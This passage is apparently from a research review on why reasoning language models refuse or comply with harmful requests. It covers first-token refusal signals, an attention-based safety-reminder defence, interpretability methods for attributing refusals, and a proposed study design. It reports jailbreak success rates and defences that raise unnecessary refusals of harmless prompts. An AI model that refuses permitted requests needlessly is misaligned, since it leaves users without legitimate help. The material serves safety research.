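In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) locate the failure at the start of the reasoning. They compared three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived a refusal direction for each layer from the chat models and measured how strongly each token's state aligned with it. While processing harmful prompts, the reasoning models partly matched the chat models, but their refusal signal dropped sharply at the first generated token, while that of the chat models stayed high.

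They measured the drop as the increase in the gap between the two models at that token, divided by the average size of the scores. On 100 harmful prompts, the result was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one and 20% for the 7-billion one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because a chat model that refuses has already begun its answer at this point, often with "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model usually writes "Okay" or "Alright" and won't begin its answer for some time. Yang and colleagues found that in the deep layers, words like "Okay" became more likely and refusal words less likely whether or not the model eventually refused. Because this drop precedes both outcomes, it can't by itself explain why a model refuses in one conversation and complies in another. The size of the drop doesn't match the amount of harm either, since the 7-billion-parameter model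 had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Their interventions show that the first token can still have a large influence. They made the reasoning begin with a safety phrase of one to eight tokens, or shifted the first generated token's state in the refusal direction. They also trained a single artificial token on 1,000 examples and placed it just before the reasoning.

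| Change | Harmful answers, 7-billion model | Harmful answers, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 37% |
| Reasoning begins with "Safety" | 20% | 4% |
| Safety phrases of 2 to 8 tokens | 16% to 28% | 4% to 11% |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15% | 7% |
| Trained token just before the reasoning | 5% | 2% |
| Token trained for the start of the prompt | 65% | 42% |

The last row serves as a control. The same training had no benefit when the token was at the start of the prompt, so its position matters. However, the table doesn't include a neutral phrase, and since the reasoning nearly always begins with "Okay" or "Alright", forcing it to begin with any other word might change what follows. The experiment with the refusal direction is less open to this objection because it doesn't force the model to begin with a safety phrase.

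Yang and colleagues found that on harmless prompts, the signal also dropped in the 8-billion-parameter model but was fairly stable in the 7-billion-parameter one. The trained token also raised the error rate on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting unnecessary refusals, from 5% to 12% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 37% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

The same model can show both an early drop and a late one. In Yin and colleagues' results, the refusal score rose gradually before it levelled off, so it could well have been low at the first token. The first token is useful for studying attention because the trace is still empty, so harmful words in the reasoning couldn't explain a link between attention to harmful words and refusal at this point.

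### Attention to a safety reminder

If attention to certain words affects whether a model refuses, it should be possible to use attention to make the model safer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ReasoningGuard*, using words they added themselves. Their defence interrupts the model's reasoning with a short reminder to be responsible and to consider whether to answer. It then generates ten continuations, measures how much each attends to the reminder and keeps the one that attends to it most.

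The method inserts the reminder early, right after whichever token in a window of at most 25 receives the most attention from later tokens in that window. This token often marks the point where the model stops restating the request and starts to work on it.

For a continuation $p$, the score is

$$\text{IAS}(p) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+B-1} \gamma_t \cdot \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{k \in R} a_{tk}^{L,h}, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{t+1}{\ell}$$

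where

- $R$ is the set of tokens in the reminder and $\ell$ is their number
- $t_0$ is the position of the first token after the reminder
- $B$ is the number of tokens measured
- $a_{tk}^{L,h}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $k$ in head $h$ of the last layer, which has $H$ heads
- $\gamma_t$ gives later tokens more weight.

Suppose the reminder has 20 tokens, $t_0$ is 40 and $B$ is 2, so that $\gamma_t$ is 2.05 for the first token and 2.10 for the second. In one continuation, the first two tokens put 0.30 and 0.20 of their attention on the reminder, and in another they put 0.10 and 0.05. The scores are 0.52 and 0.16, so the method keeps the first continuation.

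This is a fairer comparison than one between a prompt and a trace. All ten continuations attend to the same reminder, at the same distance and after the same text, so neither its length nor the choice of marked words can favour one of them. (The method can stop measuring at different points in different continuations, which may still affect the scores.)

On an 8-billion-parameter model, continuations with high attention to the reminder almost always had low harmfulness ratings, while those with low attention ranged from safe to very harmful. Low attention therefore didn't reliably indicate a harmful continuation, perhaps because a model can refuse without referring back to the reminder.

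Wang and colleagues conclude that a high score is sufficient for safety but not necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong a word for a result from one model and one set of requests. It also matters how many of the continuations were safe overall. If 90 out of 100 were safe and the score were unrelated to harm, about 18 of the 20 highest-scoring continuations would still be safe.

A continuation's wording could also explain its score. One published example with a high score reads "I think I should probably decline to help with that". A model that writes this is responding to the reminder and so will attend to it. A classifier might therefore identify the safe continuations just as well from their text, without attention weights.

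The defence as a whole worked well. The table shows averages over six tests with direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, and over three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | 7-billion Qwen | 8-billion Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the defence | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Harmful answers with the defence | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy without the defence | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy with the defence | 67.5% | 68.1% |
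| Extra time per token | 5% | 9% |

Most of the individual safety results are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so small differences between defences mean little. The results also combine the effect of the reminder with that of the ranking. Comparing the best of ten continuations with a single continuation, which involves no ranking, can separate these effects. Wang and colleagues varied the number of continuations and found that using more than five made little difference.

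The position of the reminder also mattered. With a reminder at the very start of its reasoning, the Llama model fulfilled 24% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 16% for the position chosen by attention and 45% for the position after the first sentence. The position chosen by attention was therefore the safest of the three in this test. Its F1 score for final answers on XSTest was 0.81, close to the 0.84 for the position after the first sentence and well above the 0.56 for the start.

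That is better than the results of Ri and colleagues would suggest. They tested three other defences that insert safety text into the reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, these cut compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 31–38%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 44–49%. The difference may be partly due to the test used. Without any defence, their four models refused 1–11% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 6–58% of those in a harder set, OR-Bench. A defence that makes a model too cautious could therefore look acceptable on XSTest and still cause many unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench.

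## How can the influence of the prompt and the reasoning be tested directly?

To test whether a harmful word changed the outcome, a researcher can change the word, or the model's access to it, and measure whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. Attention weights and probes do not show whether the word had such an effect. Gradients and relevance propagation estimate the effect without measuring it.

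All of these methods need a number for the outcome. The most direct one is the refusal rate over many generated answers, but this takes a lot of computation. It's quicker to keep the recorded response $y$ and compute how probable the model finds it with a prompt $x$:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t \in T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the set of response tokens to score, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The text already exists, so one run of the model is enough.

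This score can mislead a study of refusals. If a compliant answer describes how to cut a bike lock, replacing "steal" with "paint" in the prompt makes that text less probable, even if the model would comply just as readily with the new request. A better score compares the openings of a refusal and a compliant answer. If "I can't" has a probability of 0.60 and "Sure" 0.15, the difference between their logarithms is 1.4. If the replacement changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, it falls to −1.4. (This still misses refusals that open in other words.)

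### Replacing harmful words

The simplest test is to replace the harmful words with neutral ones and run the model again. The new words should have the same number of tokens as the old ones, so that the rest of the text keeps its position.

Testing one word at a time takes one run per word, or 220 runs for a prompt of 20 words and a trace of 200. Treating the harmful words in the prompt as one set and those in the trace as another takes only four runs, including one with the original text. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked whole sentences instead of single tokens, which typically made such tests 20 to 50 times faster but gave every token in a sentence the same score.

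The main source of error is that removing or replacing a harmful word changes more than the harm. Deleting the word can leave a broken sentence, and a special masking token produces text that is rare in the model's training data. A natural replacement word has its own meaning. For example, "My neighbour is away this week, so tell me how to paint his bike" still suggests that the neighbour hasn't agreed. Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them. A researcher should also replace the same number of harmless words with other harmless words, to measure how much any edit changes the output.

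### Blocking attention

Researchers can test a word's influence without changing the text by blocking attention to it. They set the attention score between a query token and the chosen word to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight on that word zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this method as attention knockout. It blocked the last token's attention to the subject of a factual statement in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking this attention in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%.

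Blocking one word increases the weights on the others, because the weights must sum to 1. In "steal the card", the weights from "card" to "steal", "the" and "card" were 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If we block "steal", they become 0, 0.27 and 0.73. The output could then change because "card" gets three times as much weight, rather than because the model lost access to "steal".

Blocking a set of words in all layers at once takes one run. To find out which layers matter, researchers block a few layers at a time. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses windows of several layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the running state. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) moves a four-layer window two layers at a time, which would take 17 runs per set of words in a model with 36 layers.

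The most serious error is that information from a blocked word can still travel through the states of later tokens, so the word may have mattered even if blocking it has no effect. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) block attention to a sentence from *all* later tokens, which closes more of these indirect routes. But this also disturbs the model more, and they acknowledge that their method assumes the disturbance doesn't cause unusual behaviour.

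Two controls help detect such a disturbance. *Deneb-Vritra* also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images distract a model, reports both how many wrong answers become right and how many right ones become wrong. A study of refusals could also count changes in both directions. If blocking harmful words turns 30 refusals into compliance and 28 compliant answers into refusals, the blocking has probably just disrupted the model.

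### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient is a slope, so multiplying it by the full change in a word's vector gives an estimate of the word's effect. One ordinary run and one backward pass, which computes the gradients from the output back to the input, give estimates for all words.

These estimates can be badly wrong when the effect isn't linear. Suppose the refusal probability is $\sigma(z)$, the function used in refusal probes, and "steal" raises $z$ from −2 to 6. Replacing the word would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.12. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

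Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{score}_k = (x_k - x'_k) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_k} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope is 0.11, which gives the correct fall of 0.88. The method needs a forward and backward pass at every step along the path. Pan and colleagues estimate that explaining a 5,000-token response token by token can take over 10 hours. Computing only one score, at the start of the answer, would take far less time. The result also depends on the baseline, which is often a vector of zeros that doesn't correspond to any word.

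Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the parts of the model that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and got an input of 4 from one source and 2 from another, the sources receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The contributions in every layer add up to the output score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient.

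The rules for dividing relevance are the main source of error, because people chose them and the model may not follow them. Early versions for transformers didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. That would be a serious omission in a study of refusals, since Weng and colleagues found that most of the push towards refusal just before the answer came from those blocks.

### Methods for long reasoning traces

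Pan and colleagues found that a standard attribution method gave the reasoning about 80% of the credit for an answer, and over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the 10% of tokens with the highest scores fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from a single example, so they only illustrate the problem.

Their method, FlashTrace, first divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning, then traces the reasoning's part further back. Suppose the answer gives 10% of its credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the reasoning in turn gets 40% of its credit from the prompt. The prompt's total is then

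$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46.$$

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace every path through the generated text back to the prompt. They report average gains of up to 40% in the faithfulness of existing methods. But the method assigns all the credit to the prompt, so it can't compare the reasoning's contribution with the prompt's. It also sets negative influences to zero, so if the model complied even though "steal" made compliance less likely, the word would get no direct credit for opposing the answer.

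*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores. It runs the model once with the original prompt and once with the chosen words masked, keeping the response fixed. One backward pass then traces the difference in the response's score back to those words. Each step uses the average slope between the two runs (0.11 instead of 0.0025 in the example with $\sigma(z)$), so the words' scores add up exactly to the measured difference.

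When an attention weight and a value change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. Suppose the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the value from 1 to 2, so their product rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, which attributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 of the rise to the weight and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to the value. The method also works in linear attention layers.

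To test faithfulness, both teams masked the highest-scoring prompt tokens in 20 steps and measured how quickly the original response became less probable. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over these steps. A lower average is better because masking important tokens should have a large effect early on.

| Method | MATH | MoreHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one sentence at a time | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
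| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| FlashTrace | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the 13 tasks in the full comparison, but the test suits it particularly well. Both DeltaTrace and the test mask words with the token that normally marks the end of a text. DeltaTrace also explains the whole response, which the test scores, while Pan and colleagues applied the older methods only to the final answer.

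FlashTrace's advantage doesn't seem to come from tracing credit back through the reasoning. On MoreHopQA, the method scored 0.127 without this step and 0.128 with it, although Pan and colleagues write that the step significantly improves faithfulness.

Neither comparison includes plain attention weights. Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace come closest, since both multiply attention weights by value vectors and estimate how much of the result reaches the output. Their results suggest that attention weights can be quite useful once we account for the value vectors. The best direct test of plain attention is still by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that averaging attention over heads did worse than using learned head weights.

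Bogdan and colleagues also compared the attention each sentence received with the effect of replacing it and letting the model continue, using 20 reasoning traces for hard maths problems. They measured attention in 16 heads, selected because they concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Attention was therefore a weak guide to how much a sentence affected the later reasoning, even in heads that seemed likely to be informative.

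### Keeping the reasoning or writing it again

If a researcher replaces the harmful words in a prompt about theft, the old reasoning may still discuss the theft. She can keep that reasoning and generate only a new answer, or let the model reason again from the new prompt. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses a framework from causal statistics that separates the prompt's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning.

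Let $P(x, r)$ be the refusal probability with prompt $x$ and reasoning $r$. The original prompt is $x_h$ and the neutral one is $x_n$, and the model writes $r_h$ and $r_n$ in response to them. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = P(x_h, r_h) - P(x_n, r_h),$$
$$\text{total effect} = P(x_h, r_h) - P(x_n, r_n).$$

The model can write different reasoning each time, so the total effect should be averaged over many new traces. Measuring it therefore takes much more compute than measuring the direct effect.

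Measurements of the direct effect can mislead because the old reasoning may no longer fit the prompt. If the prompt asks how to paint a bike but the trace says the user wants to steal one, the model may react to the contradiction.

If the prompt is changed but the text of the reasoning is kept, the hidden states of the reasoning still change, because its tokens attend to the new prompt. The direct effect of the prompt therefore includes information that reaches the answer through those states. Blocking attention only from the answer to the harmful words in the prompt leaves those states unchanged, so it tests only the answer's direct attention to those words.

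*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) studies models that solve graph problems by reasoning in vectors instead of words. Replacing up to eight earlier "thoughts" with noise left accuracy at 99% if the researchers restored the original last thought before the answer. When they let the damage spread to the last thought, they found that the earlier thoughts were necessary. In the same models, the prompt tokens describing the graph received at most 2.3% of the first layer's attention, although the problem can't be solved without knowing the graph.

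The choice of experiment can also change which parts of the reasoning seem important. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Calculations mattered most in this test. When they replaced a sentence and let the model continue reasoning, plans and changes of mind mattered more. The second test takes 100 continuations per sentence, or about 14,400 for a trace of average length in their data (144 sentences).

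They also compared the second test with blocking attention to each sentence, and found a rank correlation of 0.20 between the effects on later sentences, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because blocking measures direct effects while continuing the reasoning measures total effects. I think it is weak support for either method and a good reason not to use one in place of the other.

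Many faithfulness tests keep the reasoning fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for instance, records one trace per question and measures how probable that trace remains after each change. If its probability falls, the model would probably write something else, but the test doesn't show whether it would refuse.

### When either copy is enough

When the reasoning repeats the request, the model has two copies of the same harmful words. In this invented example, either copy is nearly enough to make it refuse:

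| Harmful words in the prompt | Harmful words in the reasoning | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.75 |
| No | Yes | 0.70 |
| No | No | 0.20 |

Removing only the prompt's harmful words lowers the probability by 0.10, and removing only those in the reasoning lowers it by 0.05. Removing both sets lowers it by 0.60. Each single removal has little effect because the model can still recognise the theft from the other copy, so testing the two sets only separately would understate how much the harmful words matter.

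The prompt's direct effect is therefore 0.10. But if the model reasons again from the neutral prompt, it has no harmful words to repeat. If it doesn't introduce any itself, the refusal probability falls to 0.20 and the total effect is 0.60.

A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a joint effect by averaging over all the orders in which one could remove the parts. With two parts there are two orders:

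| Order of removal | Loss due to the prompt's words | Loss due to the reasoning's words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Reasoning first | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.275 |

The two averages add up to 0.60. DeltaTrace divides the joint effect of a weight and a value by the same principle, but only within single operations, so its scores may differ from a Shapley split between the prompt and the reasoning.

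However, the Shapley split does not show the redundancy. Suppose the refusal probability were 0.525 with only the prompt's harmful words and 0.475 with only those in the reasoning, and the other two probabilities stayed the same. Removing the prompt's words would then lower the refusal probability by 0.325 in either order, and removing the reasoning's words would lower it by 0.275. The split would be the same as before, although neither copy could replace the other. A study should therefore report all four probabilities.

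The Shapley split also treats the two copies symmetrically, even if the model wrote the second only because it had read the first. The total effect of 0.60 better measures what the user's words caused. The split is more useful for describing how much the answer relies on each copy once both exist.

### A study design

A study of attention to harmful words could combine these tests as follows:

1. Choose requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes fulfils, and set aside a third of them. Keep different wordings of the same request together, so that none of the requests in the final test are familiar.

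2. Fix the query token before looking at any results. Use the last token before the answer, and another from before the model states a decision in its reasoning.

3. Have people mark the harmful words without seeing the answers. Exclude the attention sink, then report attention mass, within-span share and density-adjusted ratio for the prompt and the reasoning separately.

4. Match each harmful word with a neutral word from the same text that has a similar position, number of tokens and frequency in ordinary language. Compare the attention they receive.

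5. Replace the harmful words in the prompt, in the reasoning and in both, and measure the refusal rate for all four versions. Repeat this with the matched neutral words as a control. With 100 answers per version, the 95% margin of error on a difference between 0.80 and 0.70 is about 0.12, so an effect of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers it is about 0.06. A study that averages over many requests needs fewer answers for each one.

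6. Let the model reason again from the neutral prompts to measure the total effect. Generate several traces for each prompt and several answers for each trace.

7. Block attention from the query token to the harmful words, then to the matched neutral words. Count changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal.

8. On the requests set aside at the start, test whether the attention measures predict which requests have the largest effects in steps 5 and 6. Compare their predictions with those from a simple model that uses only the number of harmful words and the length of the prompt and the reasoning.
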